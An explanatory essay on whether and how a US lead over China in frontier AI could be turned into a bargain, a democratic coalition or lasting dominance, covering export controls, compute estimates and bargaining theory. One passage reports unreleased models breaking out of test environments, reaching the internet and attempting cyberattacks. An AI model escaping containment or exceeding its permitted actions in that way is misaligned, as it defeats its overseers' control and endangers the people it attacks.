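# What a durable US lead in AI is supposed to achieve: a bargain with China, a democratic coalition or lasting dominance

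## What is a durable AI lead, and what is it meant to be for?

A country has a durable AI lead if its best AI models stay ahead of its rivals' for years because the rivals cannot catch up by copying the technology, buying it or building their own. The phrase nearly always concerns the United States and China, the two countries with well-funded laboratories at the frontier, meaning at or near the highest capability yet reached. US laboratories are ahead, by two to ten months on most public estimates. Since 2022 the US government has tried to keep them ahead, chiefly by restricting the sale of advanced chips to China. Advocates of stricter restrictions now also argue that once AI does much of the research that improves AI, a lead will reinforce itself, so whoever is ahead at that point may stay ahead for a long time.

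A lead is a means to an end, but its advocates have been far more exact about how to get one than about what should follow. A government eighteen months ahead of its rival could trade the advantage for concessions, share it with allies or try to make it permanent. A lead that is big enough for one of these aims may be too small or too brief for another.

### Chips, export controls and AI that improves AI

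Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which companies install in data centres by the hundreds of thousands. US firms such as Nvidia design the best of these chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. The most advanced production lines need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds and which China cannot legally buy.

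Compute gets so much attention because it is where China is weakest. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that China invests heavily in energy, talent and compute and meaningfully lags only on compute. In 2024 China added more than ten times as much net electricity-generating capacity as the United States. But the best US-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and were probably made in about a hundred times the quantity. Chhabra spoke as head of national security at Anthropic, a US company that makes the Claude models and competes with the Chinese laboratories it wants the government to restrain.

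US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and, since November 2026, some remote use of chips. Chinese laboratories have had two main ways around them. One is to smuggle chips in or rent them in foreign data centres. The other is distillation, which needs far fewer chips. A laboratory opens many accounts with a US model, collects the model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them.

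Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from Rhodium Group on the future of US technology controls, treats it as a spectrum. At one end, laboratories have for years used AI for routine jobs such as writing code and optimising how chips run. At the other, which is not yet possible but may be near, models would build their successors with no human involved. A fundamental question in the dispute over controls, according to Rhodium, is whether reaching that end would be an inflection point that gives the frontrunner a decisive lead, or whether the effects would arrive gradually. Anthropic and many China hawks expect an inflection point. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, has played it down as one more step in ordinary AI development, and argued that tighter controls would only push China towards making its own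 chips.

### How a lead could compound

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes the case for the inflection and for acting before it. Its argument starts from chips. A laboratory with more chips can train larger models, and larger training runs have supplied most of the gains in capability for more than a decade. It can also run more of the experiments that researchers use to find better algorithms, and a better algorithm gets more capability out of every chip. Anthropic therefore calls algorithmic progress a multiplier of compute and rejects the common idea that clever Chinese engineers could use it as a substitute.

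The advantage then grows as models take over more of the research, because the research workforce increasingly runs on chips. The laboratory with the better model and more chips can run more and better AI researchers, so its next model arrives sooner and helps to build the one after it. A rival with fewer chips has to divide them between training, experiments, customers and AI researchers. In Anthropic's summary, "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", which becomes a durable lead in AI itself.

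The argument depends mostly on two of these links. The first is that better algorithms stay with the laboratory that found them, but often they have not. Anthropic says Chinese models are so close because Chinese laboratories use US chips through loopholes and copy US models by distillation. If the United States and its allies close both channels, Anthropic thinks it may be possible to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The second link is that adding AI researchers keeps speeding up progress. If research stalls on something that extra AI labour cannot supply, the loop continues but each round adds less.

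The paper imagines two versions of 2028. In the first, Washington has tightened the controls, and US models are 12 to 24 months ahead with the gap growing. When a US laboratory releases a much better model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. To show why that gap matters, Anthropic points to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software vulnerabilities and chains them into attacks on its own. Anthropic gave selected partners access to it in April 2026, and the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix almost twenty times as many security bugs in one month as their monthly average in 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it to attack US infrastructure before anyone patched the vulnerabilities.

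In the paper's second scenario for 2028, Washington has left the loopholes open. Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, and China gains more from its models than the United States does from its own, because Chinese companies, army and police adopt them faster and Chinese firms sell cheap, adequate systems across the developing world. The scenario implies that the best models alone do not settle the contest, and the paper lists four fronts on which countries compete: the capability of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability through the economic upheaval. Anthropic ranks capability first and builds its recommendations largely around it: stopping smuggling and foreign rental, tightening the rules on chipmaking equipment, punishing distillation, and promoting exports of American AI. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding is among the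 paper's critics.

### Months ahead and times ahead

People use the word "lead", as in "a lead of 12 to 24 months", for two quantities that can move in opposite directions. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, an essay on whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage (superiority great enough to impose its will on all rivals) while progress stays gradual, distinguishes the two. The first is the number of ideas that the leader has and the follower lacks. The second is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current position.

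A lead in months is easy to convert into a ratio, and back, if one knows how fast the field is moving. Effective compute combines the quantity of hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor *g* each year, a lead of *m* months is worth a ratio of *g* to the power *m*/12. The figures below are illustrative. The tenfold column represents fast but steady progress, and the hundredfold column represents a field that AI researchers have sped up.

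| Time lead | Ratio if effective compute grows 10x a year | Ratio if it grows 100x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about 2 | about 3 |
| 6 months | about 3 | 10 |
| 12 months | 10 | 100 |
| 18 months | about 32 | 1,000 |
| 24 months | 100 | 10,000 |

Capability rises much more slowly than effective compute, so a model with 32 times the effective compute is not 32 times as useful to an army or a drug company. But the table shows why advocates care so much about the difference between a six-month lead and an eighteen-month one. It also shows that a six-month lead may be a modest advantage when the field is moving slowly and a large one when it is moving fast.

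Recursive self-improvement does not necessarily lengthen the lead. Suppose that both countries follow the same curve of AI progress, with the follower starting six months later. When the leader's AI begins to speed up its research, the gap in capability widens. Six months later the follower reaches the same stage, and its own AI speeds up its research in the same way. The lead is durable but stays at six months, however steep the curve becomes. It is still worth more as the curve steepens, because six months then makes a larger difference in capability.

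The lead grows in months only if the follower progresses more slowly than the leader. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year and the follower's only fivefold, because the follower has fewer chips for running experiments and AI researchers. After two years, a lead of 6 months becomes one of about 13 months, and the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's rises from about 3 to about 13. If the leader's ideas leak to the follower, the follower speeds up and the lead shrinks. So Anthropic's case for a lead that grows in months rests mainly on unequal compute and on secrecy. Self-improvement makes each month of lead more valuable, but it lengthens the lead only to the extent that the side with more chips gains more from it.

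The record so far looks more like the constant lead. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, writes in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind the best closed ones, and finds it remarkable that the gap has stayed so stable when the open laboratories have far smaller budgets. (An open model, or open-weight model, is one whose parameters anyone can download, and a closed model is one that customers reach only through its developer.)

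### The size of the gap in late 2026

Most public measurements compare open models with closed ones. This is a rough substitute for comparing China with the United States, because the strongest open models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. It has become less reliable because some Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models closed.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a common index of test scores to find, for each open model, the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because a month had passed without a better open model. A single measurement therefore depends a lot on who released a model last. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier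 with private models, which would make the gap between the laboratories longer than the gap between their products.

Other measures show a larger gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag of the best open models on its general index at four months for the first part of 2026; an earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months. The best open model there was again Chinese, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, on purpose or by accident, so the private figure is probably more accurate.

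People who follow the AI contest professionally usually put the US lead at six to nine months. Dan Wang gives that estimate for November 2026 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Chhabra gave the same estimate at the Aspen Security Forum in July, and added that the lead would have been twelve to eighteen months if Chinese companies had not distilled US models. The longer estimate comes from an interested party, but if it is right, stopping distillation would by itself bring the United States to the lower end of Anthropic's target, without any compounding.

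None of these numbers shows a lead that has already begun to compound. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tracked cyber abilities since 2023, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On Epoch's general index, the gap widened by a month, which is too little to support a conclusion. Anthropic's claim is a forecast about what will happen after AI takes over much of the research and the loopholes close, so a flat or narrowing gap does not refute it, but no trend supports it yet.

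The US lead over China is much larger in chips than in models, where China is only months behind. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. That is a ratio of about seven, which Wang also uses. The amount of new capacity added worldwide has been growing about 2.5 times a year. If total stocks grow at that pace, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute has roughly as much as the leader had two years earlier.

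The two sides disagree about what closes most of that distance. Anthropic points to smuggling, renting compute abroad and distillation, all of which a determined government could cut back. Others would point out that following takes fewer resources than leading, because the follower already knows which ideas work, and no export rule changes that. National compute totals are also somewhat misleading, because a large share of US compute serves customers rather than training models. Nobody has tested how much of the closeness would survive a real crackdown, which is perhaps the most important unknown in the compounding argument.

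Rhodium Group has estimated how a crackdown would change the US lead in computing power. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, wherever it is located, under two policies. Under the strict policy, Washington enforces its rules against smuggling and remote access and withdraws Nvidia's licences to sell its H200 chip to China. That would double the ratio in 2027, from about 6 to 1 to about 12 to 1. Under the transactional policy, Washington lets Chinese firms rent US chips through the big American cloud companies, and the ratio would peak at 7 to 1 in 2027 and then fall. The ratio in 2030 depends heavily on how well China expands its own chip production.

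| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Transactional | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

Strict enforcement adds a lot to the US compute lead by 2027, whatever China does. After that, the lead is the same 5 to 1 whether enforcement is strict and China succeeds or enforcement is lenient and China fails. The compounding argument requires a compute lead that keeps growing to the end of the decade, which happens in only one of the four cases. Rhodium thinks the most likely course is an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the White House keeps changing whose advice it takes.

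### From a lead without a purpose to a lead with three

The United States adopted the goal of the largest possible lead before anyone had explained what the lead was for. In a speech on technology strategy on September 16, 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the country had until then used a "sliding scale" and tried only to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said this was no longer enough and that, for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, "we must maintain as large of ...".

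Sullivan wanted a lead because chips underlie advances in most sciences and in modern weapons. The sanctions on Russia earlier that year had also persuaded him that export controls could hurt an adversary and wear down its army over time. But he didn't say in the speech when the lead would be large enough or what settlement it should produce. The old policy had a target that officials could check, whereas "as large as possible" gives them no way to judge when to stop or what the United States might accept in exchange for easing off.

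Chhabra was then the senior director for technology at the National Security Council, the White House body that Sullivan ran, according to the transcript of the Brookings Institution's *Global China* (2022). Three years later, in his Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra again asked for "as large of a lead as possible", and extended it from AI to the sciences and industries that AI might transform. He now also wanted the lead to last, and said the prime question for US policy was how to keep China behind for as long as possible. He still described the lead's purpose in general terms, saying that the country that leads in AI will shape the world order of the century.

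Anthropic goes further in its May 2026 paper, arguing that democracies need a lead to get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states and that a lead gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, trade and strategic competition. In the first of the paper's two scenarios, countries align with the United States because it has the best AI, their purchases enlarge the market for American systems, and the larger coalition strengthens the lead. In this scenario, the advantage keeps growing until it deters aggression and supports an international order led by democracies.

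The paper describes an ongoing contest for advantage rather than a race that one side wins for good. That is a sensible caution, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's call for a "near-term" lead and its talk of a window that will soon shut. If the contest never ends, the United States must hold its lead indefinitely. A short lead makes sense if it leads to something that outlasts it, such as a treaty, an alliance or a position that no rival can challenge. Anthropic mentions elements of all three without choosing among them, and they conflict. China has less reason to sign a treaty with a country that intends to keep extending its lead, and partners may hesitate to join a coalition whose leader means to keep the best technology for itself.

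Sullivan has since grown warier of the idea that an advantage maintains itself. He later wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Americans had long assumed their technological lead over China to be durable, perhaps even self-sustaining, and that this assumption "has not been borne out". He was writing about technology in general, where China has turned to production, scale and control of critical inputs, not about AI that improves AI. Anyone who expects the AI lead to sustain itself has to show that this compounding loop makes it different from other technological leads.

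Advocates of a durable lead invoke three end-states, meaning lasting political arrangements that the lead would bring about.

The first aim is a bargain with China. The United States would use its lead to obtain terms that China would not accept from an equal, for example on the safety or military use of AI. Some who favour this also want the lead to allow time for pacing, a deliberate slowdown in frontier AI development while safety work catches up.

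The second is a coalition of democracies, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls an entente. Its members would gain the lead together and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support, until those countries would be worse off holding out than joining.

The third is lasting dominance, or unipolarity, in which the United States, alone or with its allies, has no rival of comparable power. A bargain or a coalition could work with a lead that holds steady for long enough, but dominance needs a lead that keeps growing or that the United States uses to stop rivals from catching up.

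## How could a lead be turned into a bargain with China, and would China accept it?

The United States could use its lead to ask China to limit the development of the most dangerous AI systems, let outsiders check its compliance, and restrain its military use of AI. In return it could offer advanced chips, a share of the benefits of its better models, or assurances that it would not use AI to attack China or undermine its government. Advocates expect a lead to help because it makes refusing a deal worse for China, which would keep falling behind. A lead also gives Washington technology to offer that China lacks.

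The main difficulty is that a lead large enough to make China want a deal may also be large enough to let the United States break it. China would give up its chance to resist in exchange for a promise it could no longer enforce.

### Three proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed an early version of such a bargain in 2024. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, argues that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) will give whoever has it a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to hold a lead of about two years and to offer China a deal once it is clear that they will win. They would guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety norms and rules that stop the most dangerous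 technology from spreading. Aschenbrenner expects China to agree because its leaders will know they have lost, and he hopes the offer will prevent a last-ditch attack on the Western projects.

He considers a treaty between equals fanciful. Arms control worked in the 1980s, he argues, because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so cheating by building a few more gained little. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that secretly starts a crash programme gains an overwhelming advantage, and each side will expect the other to try. He instead takes as his precedent the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which the United States helped countries with peaceful nuclear technology if they did without nuclear weapons. That precedent fits a deal with China badly, because most countries that took the offer had no bombs to give up, and the Soviet Union, the main US rival, kept its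 arsenal.

Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, doubts that Beijing would negotiate in good faith today. McGuire ran US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. When he wrote the article, before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China was about eight months behind by his estimate and believed it could catch up, so it did not want to sign anything that would slow it down. At the first official US–China talks on AI, in 2024, Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

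McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's mind. Washington could loosen its export controls and hope that China behaved well once it had caught up. It could wait for an AI disaster as frightening as the Cuban missile crisis. Or it could apply "maximum pressure", which he prefers, by closing loopholes in the controls and widening the lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He thinks this is feasible because China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as US firms have. If Chinese leaders saw a wide and growing gap, and saw American AI as a serious threat, they might make concessions in return for even modest limits on that AI. They would keep the agreement because better American models would help Washington catch and punish violations. Until then, he wants any dialogue to cover only safety, not export controls.

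Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, thinks the United States already has enough leverage for a small deal. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, published in Townhall during the May summit, he proposes a "competition floor". Above the floor, the United States would compete without restraint and tighten export controls further, while below it the two governments would coordinate on the use of AI as a weapon and on AI that escapes human control. He asks the two presidents only for one sentence in a joint statement acknowledging the shared risk, and for one named official on each side with the power to work out the rest. He thinks the 2024 talks produced nothing because Washington had no leverage, but this isn't fully convincing, since the chip controls had been in force for a year and a half by then.

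Neither McGuire nor Beall would offer China chips, although both report that export controls are what Chinese officials complain about. Under McGuire's bargain, China would gain some limits on American AI, and under Beall's it would gain some protection against shared dangers. But a deal like Beall's may not need a US lead, because China would want to stop terrorists from using an AI model to build a biological weapon whether it was ahead, level or behind. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, similarly says that an agreement requires mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, goes further and argues that the two governments must keep safety talks separate from their economic contest, because nobody should bargain with existential risks.

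Leverage matters for concessions that China would not make for its own sake, such as slowing its laboratories or letting foreigners inspect its data centres, and these are also the hardest to get. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thinks a sweeping agreement to slow AI is unlikely but sees an opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

Some critics also doubt that the leverage will last. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware will not by themselves stop China from developing advanced AI. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, think the controls have slowed China's efforts to catch up but only delay its getting very powerful AI. If leverage from chips is going to shrink, Washington should use it soon, which is hard to reconcile with McGuire's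 advice to build it up first.

### Why a deal should be possible

The standard way to analyse such a bargain comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that two states that fight over territory end up with some division of it, minus what the war destroyed, so both would have done better to agree on that division beforehand. In his example, two players have to divide $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each player, and both prefer any split that gives each more than that.

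The same reasoning applies to AI, with invented numbers. Suppose the United States and China are competing for influence over how the world uses advanced AI, and all of that influence is worth 1. Without a deal, the United States expects to end up with 0.6 and China with 0.4, but each side would lose 0.1 in an open conflict, which might mean anything from sabotage to war. The United States can therefore get 0.5 by fighting and will accept no less. China can get 0.3 by fighting, so it will let the United States have up to 0.7. Any US share from 0.5 to 0.7 leaves both countries at least as well off as a conflict would.

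| | Now | After the US lead has grown |
|---|---|---|
| What the US expects without a deal, before costs | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Cost of conflict to each side | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Smallest share the US will accept | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Largest US share that China will accept | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| What such a deal leaves for China | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.2 |

The first column shows why advocates expect a lead to pay. A stronger United States gets a larger share without any fighting.

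A bargain depends on the two sides roughly agreeing about who is ahead. Suppose the United States still expects 0.6, but Chinese leaders believe their own prospects are 0.65 rather than 0.4. China will then insist on at least 0.55 and the United States on at least 0.5, and no division can satisfy both. Fearon points out that talking may not fix the disagreement, because each government gets better terms if the other thinks it is stronger than it is. AI makes this worse because laboratories can keep their best models private, so neither government can easily judge the other's progress. A large and obvious lead would make agreement easier, which is a point in favour of Aschenbrenner's plan to wait until the outcome is clear.

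Fearon argues that states can usually make up for an indivisible prize with money or with concessions on other issues, so a bargain might be possible even if whoever builds superintelligence first gets everything. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) goes further and shows that some agreement better than war exists even when the prize is indivisible. But states lack a way to make each other keep it.

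### Why a growing lead makes the deal harder to keep

If the lead grows until the United States expects 0.9, as in the last column of the table, China would get nothing from a conflict, since its expected 0.1 would just cover the cost. The United States could then demand the whole prize, and China would have no better option than to agree.

China can foresee this. If it disrupts the contest now, it expects 0.4 minus the 0.1 it would lose by disrupting, or 0.3. If it waits, it may end up with 0. To make waiting worthwhile, the United States has to hand over or guarantee at least 0.3 immediately.

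The United States would gladly promise this, because a lasting division of 0.7 to 0.3 is better for it than the 0.5 it could get from a conflict today. But once its position has improved, it could get 0.8 even by fighting, so it would have no reason to settle for 0.7. The most China could count on is 0.2, and even that assumes the United States does not press its full advantage. Both countries prefer the deal to a conflict now, but they cannot have it because of a commitment problem, which is that nobody can hold the United States to its word later.

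Fearon's argument applies even when both states act in good faith. In his model, they understand each other's motives perfectly, and each knows that the other would like to avoid a war. The weaker state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it does not expect an attack. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders risked a general war partly because they expected Russia to become strong enough to get its way in the Balkans without one. By the same logic, Chinese leaders could believe every American assurance that there will be no invasion and still decide to act before the United States grows stronger.

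The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Fearon works out the condition for a single jump in power. Let *p*₁ be the rising state's chance of winning a war now, *p*₂ its chance after the jump, *c* the other state's cost of war, and *δ* the weight that both give to each period compared with the one before. The declining state does better to attack at once if

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)²

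If *δ* is 0.9, each period is worth a tenth of everything from that period onwards. If China's cost of conflict is a tenth of the whole prize, it equals the value of one full period, so *c* is 1 and the right-hand side is 0.01. A jump from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the left-hand side 0.21, far above that threshold. Even if the United States gave China everything in the first period, China would receive only 0.1 of the total, and it could get 0.3 by disrupting the contest. If the jump were only to 0.65, the left-hand side would be negative and China would do better to accept it. In this example, the threshold is a jump to about 0.68.

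Powell found that large, rapid shifts in power explain several bargaining breakdowns that scholars had treated as separate problems. These include the preventive war that Fearon describes and disputes over things that affect future bargaining, such as the Golan Heights, where a state that gives up territory now is weaker in the next negotiation. Both problems arise with AI. If China accepts limits on its training runs, it will have less to bargain with next year. If the United States sells China chips as part of a deal, it weakens its own bargaining position. Each side therefore has to consider how a concession would affect later negotiations as well as what it gives up now.

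This is a problem for anyone who wants a compounding lead in order to strike a bargain. The faster a lead compounds, the larger and quicker the shift in power, and the less China can trust a promise from the United States. A lead that held steady at six or eight months would give Washington less leverage but make its promises easier to believe. Under McGuire's plan, a dominant United States could certainly make China keep an agreement, but the plan gives China no way to hold the United States to it.

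The example may exaggerate how badly China would do, because in it AI alone determines the outcome. China also has nuclear weapons, a large army and control of critical materials. If these guaranteed it 0.3 however far the American lead grew, it could risk waiting to sign. Aschenbrenner bases his offer on the opposite view, that superintelligence would be decisive even against a nuclear power. If he is right, the guarantee he wants to give China would rest on American goodwill alone.

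### Would China accept second place?

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. Pacing is the deliberate slowdown that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had just called for, after several incidents in which unreleased models broke out of their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. Goldstein and Salib argue that to get a deal that binds both countries, the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling", which means choking off trade that China's AI development depends on.

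An equal slowdown would trouble Beijing because it would lengthen the time by which China trails the United States. In the earlier illustration, the frontier grew tenfold a year, so a six-month lead meant a ratio of about 3 in effective compute. If both countries slowed to about threefold growth a year, the ratio would stay the same, but China would need roughly a year, rather than six months, to reach the current American level.

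A threat to throttle gives China a reason to sign a deal if Washington will impose the restrictions when China refuses and hold them back when it agrees, whereas restrictions that stay in place whatever China does give it no reason to sign. In the worked example, the threat lowers what China can expect without a deal, and the deal removes the threat. McGuire would tighten the controls first and keep them out of the talks, so in his plan they create pressure, but China can't get them lifted by making concessions. The threat also has to be believable, and China might doubt it because throttling would hurt American exporters and China could retaliate by withholding materials that the United States needs.

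Chinese reactions to the American proposals have been hostile so far. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. Beijing dismissed the essay as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). A few days later the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted experts who saw little difference between the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused, and who thought both camps wanted to contain China and preserve American technological hegemony (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Thorbecke describes a similar warning about safety talks from a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster.

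These statements are weak evidence of what China would finally accept. A government that expects to negotiate has reason to sound unwilling, and Fearon's model predicts that it will. Private remarks may be more revealing, and they also suggest unwillingness. When Beall mentioned to a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they partly blame Soviet concessions for the country's decline. If Chinese leaders share this view, they will see an offer from a stronger United States as the first step toward a similar decline.

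But Beall also found that many Chinese officials understood the shared dangers and wanted to move the conversation from competition to managing risk. In 2024 the two governments agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. McGuire calls this agreement sensible but doubts that it is a model for harder ones, since it did nothing to limit China's AI development.

It is also unclear how hard China is racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The paper adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. If so, a campaign of maximum pressure could provoke the Chinese effort it was meant to defeat, and Washington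 would have used its leverage to stop something China was not yet doing.

### Ways to make a promise hold

Verification is the usual answer to mistrust. Brundage and Werner suggest that the two countries could check each other's commitments by tracking the use of computing power. They point to the Joint Verification Experiment, a late Cold War exercise in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests. This may be feasible because, as Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, the most powerful systems will probably need very large, conspicuous industrial facilities, so inspectors would not have to watch every small model. McGuire, however, thinks an agreement would be impossible to verify, at least under current conditions.

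Even if verification were perfect and China could see that the United States had broken the agreement, China would still need some way to respond. Verification helps most when the two sides are close enough in AI capability that either could hurt the other by leaving the agreement.

The leader could instead try to bind itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly commit not to trample other countries once it has the AI to do so. One idea is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the model specification, the document that sets out how a model should behave. The paper notes that current training methods sometimes fail to make models follow their specifications, so a foreign government would have to trust the training as well as the document. Commitments about how Washington will use AI could also help adversaries coerce it, so the paper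 suggests limiting them to reasonable demands such as respect for sovereignty. A president's successor may also abandon these commitments, and the erratic policy that Rhodium Group expects from Washington would make foreign governments even more cautious.

Fearon's own remedy is for a rising state to give away or limit part of its new strength, which may be worth doing if it prevents an attack. Great powers in earlier centuries had a similar practice they called compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, so that they had less reason to fight.

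A staged exchange applies this idea to AI. The two countries would trade small steps, such as a shipment of chips for a round of inspections, rather than sign one large deal. Neither would owe the other much at any point, so neither would gain much by cheating. In the worked example, China would receive its 0.3 gradually as the American lead grew, instead of relying on a promise about what it would get at the end.

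The instalments could be chips, which the United States cannot take back once it has shipped them. That makes them worth a lot to China as a guarantee, but they also strengthen China in the next round. Washington can cut off rented access to American data centres within hours, which makes it safe to offer but nearly worthless as a guarantee. Defensive technology may be a better choice than either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists it among the possible ways for the United States and China to avoid a war, along with exchanges of information to build trust and commitments to share benefits. A system that helps China protect its networks would keep working even if relations broke down. But an AI model good at finding weaknesses in software can help an attacker as much as a defender.

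Goldstein and Salib made the most far-reaching proposal of this kind in 2025, a joint AI laboratory. An American and a Chinese chief executive would run it together, and the two governments would share control and tax revenue equally. If the laboratory stayed at the frontier, both countries would get the most powerful systems at the same time, and neither would have to rely on the other's generosity. This would address the commitment problem by preventing the shift in power. It would also require the United States to give up its lead, and American policy has been moving in the opposite direction.

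They argued then that a deal makes most sense when the two countries are nearly level. They compare the contest to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. Two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race, but a runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles away, may sensibly run. If AI speeds up its own progress, each extra step ahead is worth more than the one before, so the leader has more reason to keep racing as its lead grows.

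That is a serious problem for McGuire and Aschenbrenner, who assume that a wider gap makes agreement more likely because it makes China more willing. In the footrace, a wider gap also makes the United States less willing, and both countries have to agree. A president with a two-year lead would face strong pressure at home to extend it rather than trade some of it away.

Several other writers have argued for an early deal. Brundage and Werner want Washington to act before Beijing fully mobilises its industry for AI, and to reassure Chinese leaders that the United States does not mean to destabilise their rule. In *Panda vs. Eagle*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, Brakel (2024) argues that a cooperative strategy towards China serves the American national interest much better than an adversarial one. But if the two countries agree today on how to divide the benefits and the American lead keeps growing,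 the United States will want to renegotiate later, so an early agreement also has to limit the growth of the lead.

McGuire replies that China will not sign now because it expects to close the gap. If he is right, both countries prefer to wait for better terms, the United States because it expects its lead to compound and China because it expects to catch up. At least one of them must be wrong, but the measurements so far are not clear enough to convince it.

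### The Baruch Plan

The United States has tried to bargain with a decisive technological lead before. In 1946 it was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up if the world accepted international control of atomic energy.

A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal drafted the first version in March 1946. Under this draft, an international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium mines and run the plants that could make material for bombs. It would spread those plants among several countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, everyone would know, and the other countries would have plants of their own and time to respond.

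Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose as negotiator, presented a tougher version of the plan to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. Violators would face swift and certain punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The order of events also favoured the United States, which would hand over its knowledge in stages and would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after an effective system of control was in place.

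The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded five days later by proposing the opposite sequence. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect, and would work out controls afterwards. The Soviet Union would not give up its veto. It also objected to letting a foreign authority own its mines and inspect its industry, particularly because the United States could then count on a majority in the United Nations.

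Each side asked the other to take the first large risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. The UN commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition then blocked it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

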